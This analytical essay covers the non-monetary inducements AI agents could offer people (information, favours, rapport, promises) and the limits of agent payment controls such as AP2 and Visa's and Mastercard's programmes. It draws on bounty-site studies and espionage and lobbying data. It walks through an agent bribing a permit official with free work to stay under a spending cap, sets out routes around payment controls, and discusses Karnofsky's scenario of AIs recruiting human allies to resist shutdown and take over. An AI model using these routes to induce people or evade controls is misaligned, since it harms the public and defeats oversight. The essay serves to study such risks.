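# Non-monetary inducements AI systems could offer people, and which rules could reach them

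## What an AI could offer a person, and why self-interest matters

An inducement is a benefit offered to give someone a reason to do what the offerer wants. Examples include wages, tips, discounts, bribes and the lunch a sales representative brings to a doctor's office. The offerer has nearly always been a person or an organisation, but AI agents can now make offers too. These are AI systems that use software tools to take actions, such as sending messages, opening accounts or buying things, with little step-by-step supervision. An agent that needs a signature, a parcel or a vote can try to get it by giving somebody something in return.

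Many of the controls now being developed for AI agents are payment controls, which limit, approve, identify or record the transfers of money or tokens that an agent starts. They suit an agent that pays people with money, but people also do things in return for useful information, free help, a recommendation to someone influential, company, or the prospect of a later benefit. None of these has to pass through a payment system. The size of this gap depends on what an AI can offer besides money, how readily people accept it, and whether rules about identity, disclosure or the recipient's own conduct could close the gap.

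*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) distinguishes inducement from coercion, persuasion and deception. Inducement adds a positive incentive to do the desired thing, while coercion adds a negative one, such as a threat. Persuasion changes a person's beliefs or values through rhetoric and argument, and deception leads the person to a false belief that drives the behaviour.

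Unlike a deception, an inducement can work without changing what a person believes. A night porter who takes $20 to leave a side door unlocked has the same beliefs about the door as before, and he may know exactly who is paying and why. Correcting false claims will not help, since he believes none, and neither will teaching him to spot bad arguments. Inducement and deception overlap in practice, since a promise that the offerer never means to keep is a deception that looks like an inducement. But being better informed does not make people safe from a pure inducement.

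### Six channels

An AI could offer a person six relevant kinds of benefit, called channels here: money, information, services and favours, reputation, emotional rapport, and promises of future reward.

Money is the easiest inducement to picture, because a website already invites AI agents to hire people for errands. The site, RentAHuman, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. An AI called Symbient used it to offer $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded spot with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported the offer and said the platform was probably a gimmick.

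AI agents probably do offer people cash in the open, but on a small scale, and how often they pay it is unclear. For a later count, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that advertised an actual task. Nearly half of those asked for some action in the physical world. The platforms' own data named an agent or bot as the requester for 72 of the 779, about 9%, and those 72 came from only 20 display names. Two rival markets were almost empty. Users or platforms supply the requester labels, which can't show who really designed or supervised a task, and the public listings don't show whether anyone did the work or got the money.

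The other five channels, which don't need a marketplace, are information, services, reputation, emotional rapport and promises of future reward. An AI that has read every planning notice in the county can tell a café owner which street is about to lose its parking. An AI can also sort a year of receipts for a self-employed plumber for free, or help the plumber's reputation by posting a warm public review. A companion chatbot (an AI product designed to hold a continuing personal relationship with its user) can build emotional rapport with a widower by asking about his day every evening and bringing up what he told it last week. A shopping assistant can promise a shopkeeper a future reward by saying, "give my user a discount today and I will send you customers in the spring".

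The list resembles an earlier one in social psychology. *Effect of Resource Similarity on Satisfaction with Exchange* (Teichman and Foa, 1975) uses a classification of what people give one another: love, status, information, money, goods and services. Five of the six channels match it closely if status stands for reputation and love, defined there as affectionate regard, warmth or comfort, covers rapport. Goods are not a separate channel because an AI without a body would usually have to buy them, which makes the offer one of money. Promises are included because any of the other benefits can come later.

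### Why self-interest is enough

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that a person can help a dangerous AI without having been fooled by it. In one of her cases, a person must choose between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that the AI lawyer is badly motivated and that humanity is slowly losing power as resources drift to such systems. They care about this, but hiring the AI would add very little to the drift and would save them $9,900, so they hire it.

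In her other, higher-stakes case, a developer must decide whether to deploy the biggest model yet and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. The developer values the future of humanity a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their own career. Even if they valued it ten times as much, a 1% chance of losing that future would matter to them only a tenth as much as losing their career, and calling off the project would damage their career more than that.

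Both cases involve an externality, like river pollution, in which the person who acts gets the benefit and most of the harm falls on others. Grace adds that coordination problems make the harm seem smaller still, because someone who expects others to take the same step anyway will see little harm in taking it first. Her essay concerns people who choose to use or deploy AI systems, and nobody in it receives an offer from one. The reasoning still applies, because it depends on who benefits and who is harmed, regardless of who proposed the trade. However, Grace does not measure the effect, and she bases her premise that people count distant strangers for much less than themselves on the everyday observation that few people send large parts of their wealth to those who are poorer.

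Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to firms and governments in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose ground to rivals that hand decisions over to AI, so people could give up their influence step by step without any AI coordinating to take it. An AI that deliberately offered inducements would be offering them to people who already had a competitive reason to hand over control.

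People who share a harm often don't band together against it, and *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models why. In the model, one movement wants to limit AI to uses that assist people, and another wants AI to replace people. The two fight a series of battles, and the odds in each depend on the size of the factions that meet, so a movement split into many small factions is weak in every battle. If the opponent is strong enough, a movement has the best chance of winning when it is completely united, and each further split lowers that chance.

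Whether the pieces merge is up to the members. Joining costs each of them something now, and each collects a benefit in every later period if their side wins. A member votes against the merger when

B × Δq < K

where K is the cost now, Δq is the rise in the chance of winning that unity would bring, and B is the total of the later benefits after discounting for delay. Suppose, for illustration, that victory is worth $1,000 a year to a member, that unity adds 10 percentage points to the chance of it, and that joining costs $500. A patient member, who values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, finds B to be about $19,000 and joins, because a tenth of that is well above $500. A member who values next year's dollar at 37 cents finds B to be about $590. A tenth of that is $59, and this member stays out.

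A member can fail the test through impatience or through defeatism, which is Park and Tegmark's term for thinking the opponent so strong that nothing will make a difference. Defeatism drives Δq towards zero, and it closely resembles the attitude of Grace's person who expects others to go ahead anyway. A third kind of member, the "collaborationist", expects to do better if the other side wins. This makes B negative, so they vote against unity even when they would give up nothing by joining.

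The model makes strong assumptions. Every member maximises their own expected payoff, any one member can veto the merger, and the opponent is already powerful. Park and Tegmark's opponent is a movement of people and firms that offers members no inducements. These have to be added to the model, most naturally in two places. A benefit that a member would forfeit by joining raises K, and a credible promise of good treatment after the opponent wins can turn B negative. Under a unanimity rule, the opponent then needs to win over only the member who is easiest to persuade. Few real unions, professions or legislatures give every member a veto, so the model probably overstates what winning over one member can achieve. Park and Tegmark claim only preliminary support for the model, from historical cases and public remarks by AI industry leaders.

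### The acceptance condition

For one person weighing one offer, the argument comes down to an inequality. A self-interested person accepts when

m + v + r > c + f + H/N

On the left, m is money, v is the value to the person of any other immediate benefits, and r is the expected value of promises, which is their value if kept multiplied by the chance that the offerer keeps them. On the right, c is the effort and moral discomfort involved, and f is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the penalty. H is the collective harm, N is the number of people who share it, and H/N is the person's own share.

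Suppose an AI agent is trying to get a city official to approve a building permit application that should be rejected. Approval would cost the city of 1 million residents $50 million, and her share would be $50. She estimates the expected penalty at $2,000 (for example, a 2% chance of losing $100,000 in earnings) and values the effort and the burden on her conscience at $1,000. The offer therefore has to be worth more than $3,050 to her.

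Now suppose that a payment control caps what the agent can transfer at $500. Cash alone fails:

500 < 1,000 + 2,000 + 50

But the agent can also do professional work for her without charge, and if she values that work at $3,000, the offer passes:

500 + 3,000 > 1,000 + 2,000 + 50

She comes out $450 ahead and the city loses $50 million. The cap worked exactly as intended but did not prevent this outcome. With a cap of zero, the same package would fall $50 short, and a little more free work would make up the difference.

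The size of the collective harm hardly affects her decision. The harm could rise to nearly $500 million before she would refuse because of her own share of it. A small change in the penalty affects her decision far more. If the chance of getting caught rose from 2% to 2.5%, f would rise to $2,500 and she would refuse the same offer.

A serious objection to the example concerns c. The condition treats her conscience as a fixed sum, $1,000 less whatever her effort is worth, however large the harm to others. If she had any steady concern for her neighbours, that sum would grow with the harm, and even slight concern could change her decision. If she counted each dollar that other residents lost as a thousandth of a cent to herself, $50 million of losses would add $500 to her costs, and she would turn the agent down. Almost everyone cares at least that much about a harm they can foresee.

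The condition is still believable because harms are seldom so plain. If the loss had only a 1% chance of happening, the same faint concern would add $5. If she thought a colleague would sign the permit anyway, her concern might add nothing. The condition is therefore least believable where one person's act plainly hurts others, and most believable where the harm is uncertain, distant or apparently bound to happen, which are the circumstances AI Impacts describes.

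Adding everything up in dollars is also a simplification. Money, praise and company do not trade at fixed rates, and an experiment by Teichman and Foa suggests how unsatisfying some exchanges between such things can be. Each of 120 women students waited with a confederate posing as another participant, who led her to give one of the six resources and then gave her either money or friendliness in return. The experimenters added up six ratings to measure each student's satisfaction with the exchange. Students who gave goods and got money averaged 29.9, those who gave affection and got money averaged 25.5, and those who gave money and got friendliness averaged 23.4, the lowest of any group.

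The groups had ten students each, and not every prediction held. Students who gave affection and got affection back were less content than Teichman and Foa expected, perhaps because the confederate had solicited it. Satisfaction after an exchange also differs from willingness to enter one. Still, the result suggests that v should stand for what a benefit is worth to this person in this setting, not its market price. The permit official might welcome $3,000 of help with her own paperwork but take offence at $3,000 in cash. Economics offers no ready exchange rate either. Foa and Foa (1980) remarked in *Resource Theory* that trades of money for services or information do not fit easily into the elegant formulas that economists apply to trades of money for merchandise.

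### Recruitment by AI as a forecast

Holden Karnofsky described an early version of the worry in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that many AI systems with roughly human abilities are coordinating to overthrow humanity, and considers how they might avoid being switched off. They would need property and servers beyond anyone's reach, which human allies could rent for them. Some allies might act under threat or by mistake. Karnofsky imagines the AIs giving others valuable intellectual property and instructions for making lots of money, and sincerely promising to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. Because the property would officially belong to a human, the authorities could find the scheme very hard to detect.

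In the acceptance condition, these offers consist of v and r, and m can be zero. An ally who follows the AI's instructions for making money earns it from customers or the market, so the AI never pays the ally.

In the permit example, the official's share of the harm was trivial. If the harm is the death or subjection of everybody, a person's share is their whole life, and H/N is no longer small. A self-interested person would then help the AI only if they expected an exemption or thought their help barely changed the odds. A promise of better treatment, if believed, could create the first expectation. In the second case, someone who values their life at $10 million and believes that renting out one server adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe should, by this reasoning, charge $10 for the risk.

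Karnofsky calls the part of his essay that works out these details "necessarily speculative", and the deliberate recruitment of people by AI systems for their own ends is a forecast. Later evidence on whether such offers would work comes mostly from people who have induced other people, from commercial products that hold their users' attention or affection, and from tests. For example, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 participants on how far AI systems could steer their financial decisions, such as purchases, and their emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. The experiment addressed the worry that AI systems would exploit biases and emotional weak points, so it bears only indirectly on a person who has understood an offer and likes the terms.

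## What payment controls on AI agents check

The $500 cap in the permit example is a crude version of the checks that payment companies have been building since 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases that an AI agent makes on a person's behalf, and Visa and Mastercard run programmes for agents that pay by card. All three are industry rules that a developer accepts by joining. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its passwordless sign-in standards. Banks also have an older legal duty to know who their account holders are, whether a person or a program starts the payment.

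### One payment from instruction to settlement

Suppose a woman goes to bed after asking her agent to buy black running shoes in size 10.5 for no more than $150, a request close to an example in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce*.

Several checks took place before she typed anything. When she opened her account, her bank had to establish who she was, which in the United States means collecting her name, date of birth, address and identification number and verifying her identity. When she added her card to the agent, the bank that issued it could confirm that it was her, using methods that Visa says include a one-time code and the bank's own app. She also set up a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone that she unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint. The agent stored a token in place of her card number. The agent's developer had to give Visa its legal name, its website and either a business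 identifier, such as a tax number, or details of the bank that already handles its payments. Mastercard (2025) also said, when it announced its Agent Pay programme, that agents would have to register and pass verification before they could pay.

To get her permission for this purchase under AP2, the agent repeats the request back to her and drafts a spending mandate, a recorded authorisation that specifies what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. The mandate has two halves, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. She will be asleep when the agent finds the shoes, so she signs "open" versions, which contain limits instead of a final price. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the screen where she signs must run on predictable code with no language model.

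The limits come down to a few comparisons. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the kinds available, including permitted shops, permitted cards, a price range, a range of dates and, for repeated purchases, a total budget. A payment of amount a passes if the mandate allows the shop, the card and the date, and if

L ≤ a ≤ U and S + a ≤ B

where L and U are the lowest and highest permitted prices, S is what the agent has already spent under the mandate, and B is the budget. If she had authorised monthly purchases with a budget of $1,000 and the agent had spent $880, another $110 would pass and another $130 would fail, although both are under $150.

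During the night the agent finds a pair for $139. The shop can check a digital signature in the agent's request to confirm that Visa has approved the agent, using a method set out in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* reports that Visa calls the wider idea "know your agent", after the banks' duty to know their customers. The shop then signs an offer that fixes the goods and the price. The agent closes the two mandates by adding those details and signing with its own key.

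A credential provider, such as the company behind a digital wallet, makes the comparisons above and releases a payment token only if all of them pass. The shop separately checks that the basket fits what she asked for, and if it cannot tell, it can require her to come back and confirm. In the system that Visa is rolling out, the token covers one merchant and one amount, and Visa compares the shop's charge with both. A $189 charge against a $139 token would fail that check.

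The charge next goes to the bank that issued her card, and it may carry a signal that an agent took part. Any party to the payment can challenge it, for example by sending her to her banking app to approve it. Visa also applies its existing fraud models to agents' purchases and says those models blocked roughly $40 billion of fraud in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers*. Fraud models are designed to detect payments the cardholder did not want, such as those made with stolen cards or hijacked accounts, so they have much less to detect in a payment that suits both the payer and the payee.

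Once the bank approves the charge, the shop and its payment processor each sign a receipt. Every receipt contains a hash of its mandate, a short code computed from the mandate that changes if anyone alters the mandate. If she later complains that she never wanted the shoes, the parties can check the mandates and receipts together to see what she approved. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a similar record that Mastercard developed with Google, which links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase.

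The designers of both systems limited what each company can see. Under AP2, the companies that check a Payment Mandate receive the payee, the amount, the card, a hash in place of the basket and sometimes risk signals. They do not receive the conversation between the user and her agent, which the protocol is designed to keep private. This protects the privacy of the woman buying shoes, but it also means the bank learns nothing about what else the agent said, did or offered, or to whom.

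All these checks verify that the user authorised the payment and that it went where she intended. They protect her from her agent, and the shop and the bank in a dispute. They give other people little protection if she wants to make the payment and the agent cooperates, because a user who wanted to bribe someone could sign a valid mandate.

### What people do for money on RentAHuman

The running shoes come from a shop, but payments on the errand site RentAHuman buy a person's actions. The purpose of those actions matters more than whether the payer approved the price. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 bounties, or paid tasks, publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after its launch.

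Two researchers independently marked each bounty as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six kinds of abuse. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for relevance and 0.81 for the kind of abuse, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They discussed 24 disagreements about relevance and counted a bounty as harmless if they still could not agree.

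The abuses were opening accounts in bulk, standing in for someone at work or in job interviews, gathering information about places and people, inflating social media followings, getting past login checks, and collecting referral bonuses. Information-gathering was the largest group, with 12 bounties, but some of these may have been innocent. One automated series was for phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours. The total number of abuses is uncertain, because the six groups add up to 35 bounties, about 12% of the sample, while the test of safeguards counts 51 cases, about 17%. Half of all the bounties on the site paid $25 or less per worker.

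Of the 303 bounties, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels. Posters sent 52 with a software key and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The median gap between successive posts was four minutes for programmatic posts and about 34 minutes for website posts. One account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some postings asked workers to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's computer could use.

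Mehta and Deshkumar call the 32.7% programmatic share a lower bound, because a program that controls a web browser looks like a human visitor. That reasoning applies to automated posting but not to autonomous posting, since a person can post with a software key, and a simple script can post every 28 seconds without an AI deciding anything. The five busiest programmatic accounts, which show the clearest signs of automation, together posted 49 bounties. The programmatic share fell to 24.3% after the launch week. The site's own label is little help, because it marked 300 of the 303 bounties "human", including all those posted through programmatic channels.

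In YeckehZaare's later count, platform data named an agent or bot as the requester for about 9% of tasks, which suggests a smaller share. Software probably posted between a tenth and a third of the tasks in the two samples. Neither study establishes that an AI chose its own goal and hired a person to pursue it. For the postings that come closest, Mehta and Deshkumar say they can't rule out a human operator.

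The researchers also tested seven simple screening rules on the same bounties. The rules covered signs such as wording about creating accounts, requests to move the conversation to a private messaging app, and large numbers of places at a low price. Together they flagged 52 bounties, 51 of them abusive and one harmless. The rules are probably less accurate than this suggests, because they were written after the researchers had labelled the bounties used in the test. The researchers acknowledge that a careful poster could get round the rules by rewording a request or splitting up a large one.

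Most of the rules screen the text of the task, which a bank does not have. One bounty offered $60 an hour to someone who would take another person's place in job interviews and daily team calls, and to the bank that payment would look like any other freelance fee. The safeguards that Mehta and Deshkumar propose therefore apply mostly to the marketplace and the agent. They include limits on how fast one agent can post, human approval for risky tasks, accurate labels on who or what is hiring, and controls in the software that connects agents to the site.

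They also want changes to escrow, in which the site holds the requester's money until the work is done. One of the authors applied for a bounty that asked people to follow an Instagram page, followed the page, sent a screenshot as proof and was never accepted or paid. Of 37 bounties marked as completed, 35 recorded no hired worker, and they take this as a sign that requesters often get work without paying for it. This is thin evidence, since requesters on a new and quiet site might close their listings by hand for many reasons. But the Instagram case shows that the prospect of money can get a task done without anyone starting a payment.

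### Three gaps

The controls in each of these systems act only on payment requests. When someone or something asks to move an amount from a payer to a payee, software compares those details with the limits. An agent that tells a café owner which street is about to lose its parking makes no such request, so no credential provider receives a mandate, no bank screens a charge, and no receipt exists afterwards. The agent could still share this information if its spending limit were zero.

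Some failures occur only because the controls don't cover a payment. An agent that holds cryptocurrency in its own wallet has no card issuer to refuse a transfer, and posters priced 13 of the 303 RentAHuman bounties in cryptocurrency. Payment companies can extend their controls to some of this activity. Mastercard has already introduced a service for payments between machines, with enforced spending limits and settlement by card or stablecoin, a digital token pegged to an ordinary currency. But three gaps would remain even if checks like these covered every payment by an AI agent.

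The largest gap in payment controls is offers that involve no transfer. The agent in the permit example did $3,000 worth of professional work for the official without charge. Somebody paid a cloud company for the computing, but that payment was part of a larger bill and did not identify her. The agent's developer may have kept a log of the conversation, which would be far better evidence than any bank record, but payment controls do not collect such logs.

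When a third party makes the transfer, there is a payment, but no agent started it. Suppose the agent works for a property developer and mentions to one of the developer's suppliers that the official's brother is looking for a job. The supplier, hoping for more business, hires him. The supplier authorises his wages and pays them from its own account, so there is no mandate to check and no agent signal for the bank to notice. The same gap exists when a shopping assistant rewards a shopkeeper with extra customers, since the customers pay, and when the AI in Karnofsky's scenario gives its human allies instructions for making money.

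The remaining gap is a transfer that the agent makes itself and that looks like an ordinary purchase. If the official designs logos in her spare time, the agent can pay her $500 for a logo worth $100, and $400 of that is an inducement. The payee is real, the amount is within the limit, and the receipt correctly records the sale of a logo. The agent could also order a case of wine from an approved shop and have it sent to her house. The payee would then be the shop, and a Payment Mandate does not include her address.

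A list of permitted payees can narrow this last gap. If the user has approved only three shoe shops, the agent can't pay anyone else for a logo. The list is much less useful for an agent that hires freelancers, because the user can't name them all in advance. Buying an overpriced logo from the official leaves a record with her name on it, which an investigator who already suspects her could find. In the third-party case, the record names only the supplier and the brother.

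### The case for payment controls

Money is still the most convenient thing to offer a stranger, because an agent can offer it without first getting to know them. Helping a café owner with information requires learning something about his street, and building rapport with a widower takes many evenings. On RentAHuman, half of the bounties drew 29 or more applications. One plainly dubious bounty offered $15 to people who would open new accounts, and it drew 87 applications for 15 places. Some applicants might not have done the work, but few other benefits would attract that many strangers to an anonymous posting.

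Money is also divisible, so an agent that pays in cash can raise its bid a dollar at a time until the permit official agrees. She will accept an offer worth slightly more than $3,050 to her. Free professional work comes in larger pieces, and its value to her depends on whether she has paperwork that needs doing. An agent that misjudges her need could offer $3,000 of work that she would have paid only $400 for.

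The recipient can also trust money as soon as she receives it. If an unknown agent promises her $1,000 and has a 10% chance of delivering, the promise is worth $100, a tenth of what the money would be worth in her account. The unpaid Instagram follower doesn't contradict this, because he had only been promised a payment. If controls limited agents to promises and favours, agents without a track record would find it much harder to recruit people.

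Many other benefits turn into money later, which leaves a trace in the recipient's accounts. A café owner who moves before the parking disappears keeps his customers, and his takings show it. A shopkeeper who receives customers from an agent in the spring has to bank the sales. Banks, auditors and tax inspectors can examine these accounts whatever role an AI played. But the accounts show only that business was good, and they become evidence of a favour only if somebody suspects one. Benefits that save money leave a fainter trace, such as the absence of an accountant's bill for a plumber who gets free bookkeeping, and company and praise may leave none.

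An AI also needs money for much of what it might give away. Goods, advertising, paid databases and couriers all cost money, as does the computing the agent runs on. An organisation using Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, the service for payments between machines, sets an agent's permissions and spending limits before the agent buys anything from other suppliers. A tight spending limit prevents almost all gifts of goods, but it restricts information and written work much less because these can cost very little to produce. If the official's paperwork took $20 of computing, an agent with $500 to spend could do the same for 25 officials.

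Finally, payment controls leave a record that can deter the recipient. Suppose that a recorded payment from an agent raises the official's chance of getting caught from 2% to 5%. Her expected penalty then rises from $2,000 to $5,000, and an offer that includes cash has to be worth more than

1,000 + 5,000 + 50 = $6,050

She would have accepted the earlier package of $500 in cash and $3,000 in free work at a 2% risk, but it is now far from enough. The cash adds $500 to her benefits and $3,000 to her expected penalty, so the agent does better to leave it out. If the agent offers only free work, the risk stays at 2% and work worth $3,100 to her is enough.

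The record has nearly doubled the price of a cash bribe but has had no such effect on favours. This is a substantial gain only if few officials want the favours an AI can do for them.

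## How often people are swayed without cash: spies, legislators and doctors

Nobody has counted how many officials would accept free work from an AI, but records of espionage, lobbying and drug marketing to doctors allow a comparison between money and other benefits that people have used to influence each other. If most of the influence in those records came from something other than money, payment controls on AI agents would probably miss most of the influence that AI systems could have.

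The comparison is hard because people who act without pay have not always been swayed by a non-monetary offer. Some act out of belief and would have done so anyway. Others want money but are caught before they are paid.

### Americans who spied

The best counts come from Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a report for a US defence research centre. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including some who defected, died or received immunity before trial. Herbig groups them by when they began. The last two rows of the table are calculated by subtraction from her counts.

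| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Received no payment (where known) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 41 of 68 (60%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | 94 of 172 (55%) |
| Money was the only motive | 20 (29%) | 26 (35%) | 7 (10%) | 53 (25%) |
| Money was one of several motives | 21 (31%) | 32 (43%) | 30 (45%) | 83 (40%) |
| Money was not a motive | 27 (40%) | 16 (22%) | 30 (45%) | 73 (35%) |

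Of these 172 spies, 94 were unpaid, but the authorities intercepted 46 of those 94 before they could hand anything over. Excluding those 46 lowers the unpaid share from 55% to 38% (48 of 126). The unpaid share jumped to 60% in the 1980s, even though money was most often the only motive in that decade, because a number of young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets and usually failed.

Half of those 48 acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not seek payment. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades because they believed in its revolution. No control on payments or other inducements would have stopped them. The other 24 people, about a fifth of the 126, went unpaid for some other reason.

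The spies' motives give a more direct test. Suppose a perfect payment control had stopped all 209 people from being paid. The 53 who spied only for money would have had no reason to spy, and the 73 who had no interest in money would have spied anyway. The other 83 are uncertain, because nobody knows whether their remaining motives would have been enough (in the acceptance condition, whether v + r still exceeds the costs when m is zero). The control would therefore have failed to stop between 35% and 75% of the spies. The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range, since money was the main motive for 49 of the uncertain 83.

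Many of the remaining motives, such as disgruntlement with an employer or divided loyalty, are not benefits that anyone offered. Herbig's closest categories to a non-monetary inducement are ingratiation, which means trying to win the favour of a lover, relative, friend or handler, and recognition, which covers career advancement and the satisfaction of being treated as an expert. Ingratiation or recognition was the main motive for 21 people (10%), while money was the main motive for 102 (49%).

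Ingratiation and recognition were more common as motives of any strength. Between 40 and 67 people (19% to 32% of the total) had at least one of them. This is a range because the published counts don't show how many people had both. Both motives became more common over time. Ingratiation played some part for six of the 68 people in the earliest group and 22 of the 67 in the latest, and recognition rose from two people to 18.

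The decline of money as a motive is easy to overstate. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the latest group, or 55%. Herbig's summary gives 28%, but that is a share of all the motives recorded, not of people. The types of offence also changed. The latest group includes seven people who leaked secrets to the press or public, and more people convicted of breaking export controls or acting as unregistered foreign agents. Leakers seldom expect a fee, but even if all seven were among the unpaid, leaving them out would reduce the unpaid share only from 68% to 63%, so they explain only a little of the rise in that share since the early Cold War.

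Two weaknesses in the data matter more. First, Herbig's coders inferred motives from press reports, books and court papers, and she warns that spies tend to justify themselves after they are caught, so someone who sold secrets for cash has reason to claim a principle afterwards. Second, the data leave out everyone who was never caught. Sudden wealth can expose a spy, as it helped expose Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer on less than $70,000 a year who paid over $500,000 in cash for a house. Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who took no salary from Cuba, spied for more than 16 years before she was caught. Unpaid spies may therefore be harder to catch than paid ones, which would make the true unpaid share higher than the data show. But anyone who walks into a foreign embassy that the FBI is watching is likely to be caught early, before being paid, which would raise the unpaid share in the data.

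Of the 207 spies whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 57 by a foreign intelligence service and 30 by friends or family. An AI looking for help would be in the recruiter's position, but Herbig does not report the recruited spies' motives separately.

### What recruiters offer besides money

One of her cases shows how hard it is to separate the benefits. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was collecting information for a contact in China, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Kuo took him to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there. He also raised the prospect of a partnership in a defence consulting firm, which Bergersen hoped would be his next career. A hidden FBI camera eventually filmed Kuo putting a bundle of banknotes in Bergersen's shirt pocket.

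Herbig lists Bergersen's motives as money first, then ingratiation and recognition. Kuo gave Bergersen cash, entertainment, friendship and a promise over the same period, so it is unclear whether Bergersen would have handed over documents for the friendship and the promise alone. Kuo also paid another source, retired Air Force officer James Fondren, $800 to $1,500 apiece for "opinion papers" that drew on classified reports. Those payments resemble the overpriced logo in the permit example because they were nominally consulting fees.

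Recruiters themselves question how far money explains why people spy. CIA officers have traditionally learned that people spy for money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) or ego. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Burkett argues that this list is too crude and that officers should study six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The most relevant here are reciprocation, liking and commitment.

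Reciprocation begins with a small favour, such as help with a visa or advice on a minor problem, which makes the target feel indebted. Liking grows from shared interests, flattery and time spent together, until the target sees the officer as one of the few people who understand them. Commitment starts with a request for something trivial, such as the classic example of an office's internal telephone directory. A target who has handed over one harmless document wants to seem consistent and finds it harder to refuse the next request.

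These principles affect different terms of the acceptance condition. A favour adds to v, but a harmless first step probably works by reducing c, the discomfort of taking the next one. A recruiter can also reduce f, the expected penalty. When Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985, he planned a single trade of information for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who met him, paid the money, then told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his safety and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote out a list of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

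A bank record of that meeting would have shown the $50,000 but not the offer of protection, which led Ames to provide the list. But Ames went on to receive an estimated $2.7 million, so his case is hardly an example of influence without money. Burkett argues that money often starts a relationship that other things then deepen. He also warns that officers can damage the relationship if they treat a committed agent as hired help.

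This is a practitioner's advice. Burkett draws on Cialdini's experiments with ordinary requests and on famous spy cases, but he doesn't compare recruiters who relied on these principles with recruiters who relied on cash. The cases are also ambiguous. He thinks Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s, was moved partly by a case officer who reminded him of his older brother. But Popov also had a wife and a mistress to support, so the money may have mattered too.

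### Access, free labour and connections in Congress

Researchers have studied money in politics far more than money in espionage, but they agree less than one might expect. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015) describes a large literature that had converged on the view that most available evidence cannot show what contributions do. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, so a friendly vote after a donation is little evidence that the money influenced it.

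Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided the problem with a randomised experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members who lived in their districts. All the prospective visitors had donated to campaigns, but the organisation revealed this only to some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior policymakers made themselves available between three and four times as often when their offices had been told.

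Since the offices were split into two groups at random, being known as a donor caused the difference. Kalla and Broockman point out in their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that none of these donors had a famous name or mentioned huge gifts. The experiment measured only access, so it does not show that donors changed how officials voted. It is also unclear why donors got more access. ThinkProgress quotes the two researchers as saying that officials may hope to raise money from donors, but may also expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote.

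Being known as past donors was enough to get the visitors a meeting, without any offer of money in return. If the hope of future donations explains this, they were offering something closer to r than to m.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists are useful to legislators in another way. It starts from three facts that are hard to explain if interest groups buy votes. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them and so don't need persuading. Groups with little money or electoral influence, such as think tanks, still get plenty of access. And where researchers have found a link between contributions and votes, the price looks very low. In one careful study, farm groups appeared to win votes on the 1985 farm bill with an average increase of $180 in their contributions.

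Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mostly a subsidy. In their account, a legislator cares about many issues but has too little time, information and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist gives her research, political intelligence and labour for one of them, which lets her do more on it without changing her preferences.

Suppose a member of Congress has 100 hours of staff time and splits it evenly between a fisheries bill and a flood insurance bill, both of which she supports. A fishing group offers to match every hour her staff spend on the fisheries bill with an hour of its own work. Even if she keeps the same split, the fisheries bill gets 100 hours of work instead of 50. If the offer leads her to move some staff hours from flood insurance to fisheries, the fisheries bill gets even more work and the flood insurance bill gets less. Either way, the group has increased the work done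 on its bill without paying her or changing her mind about either bill.

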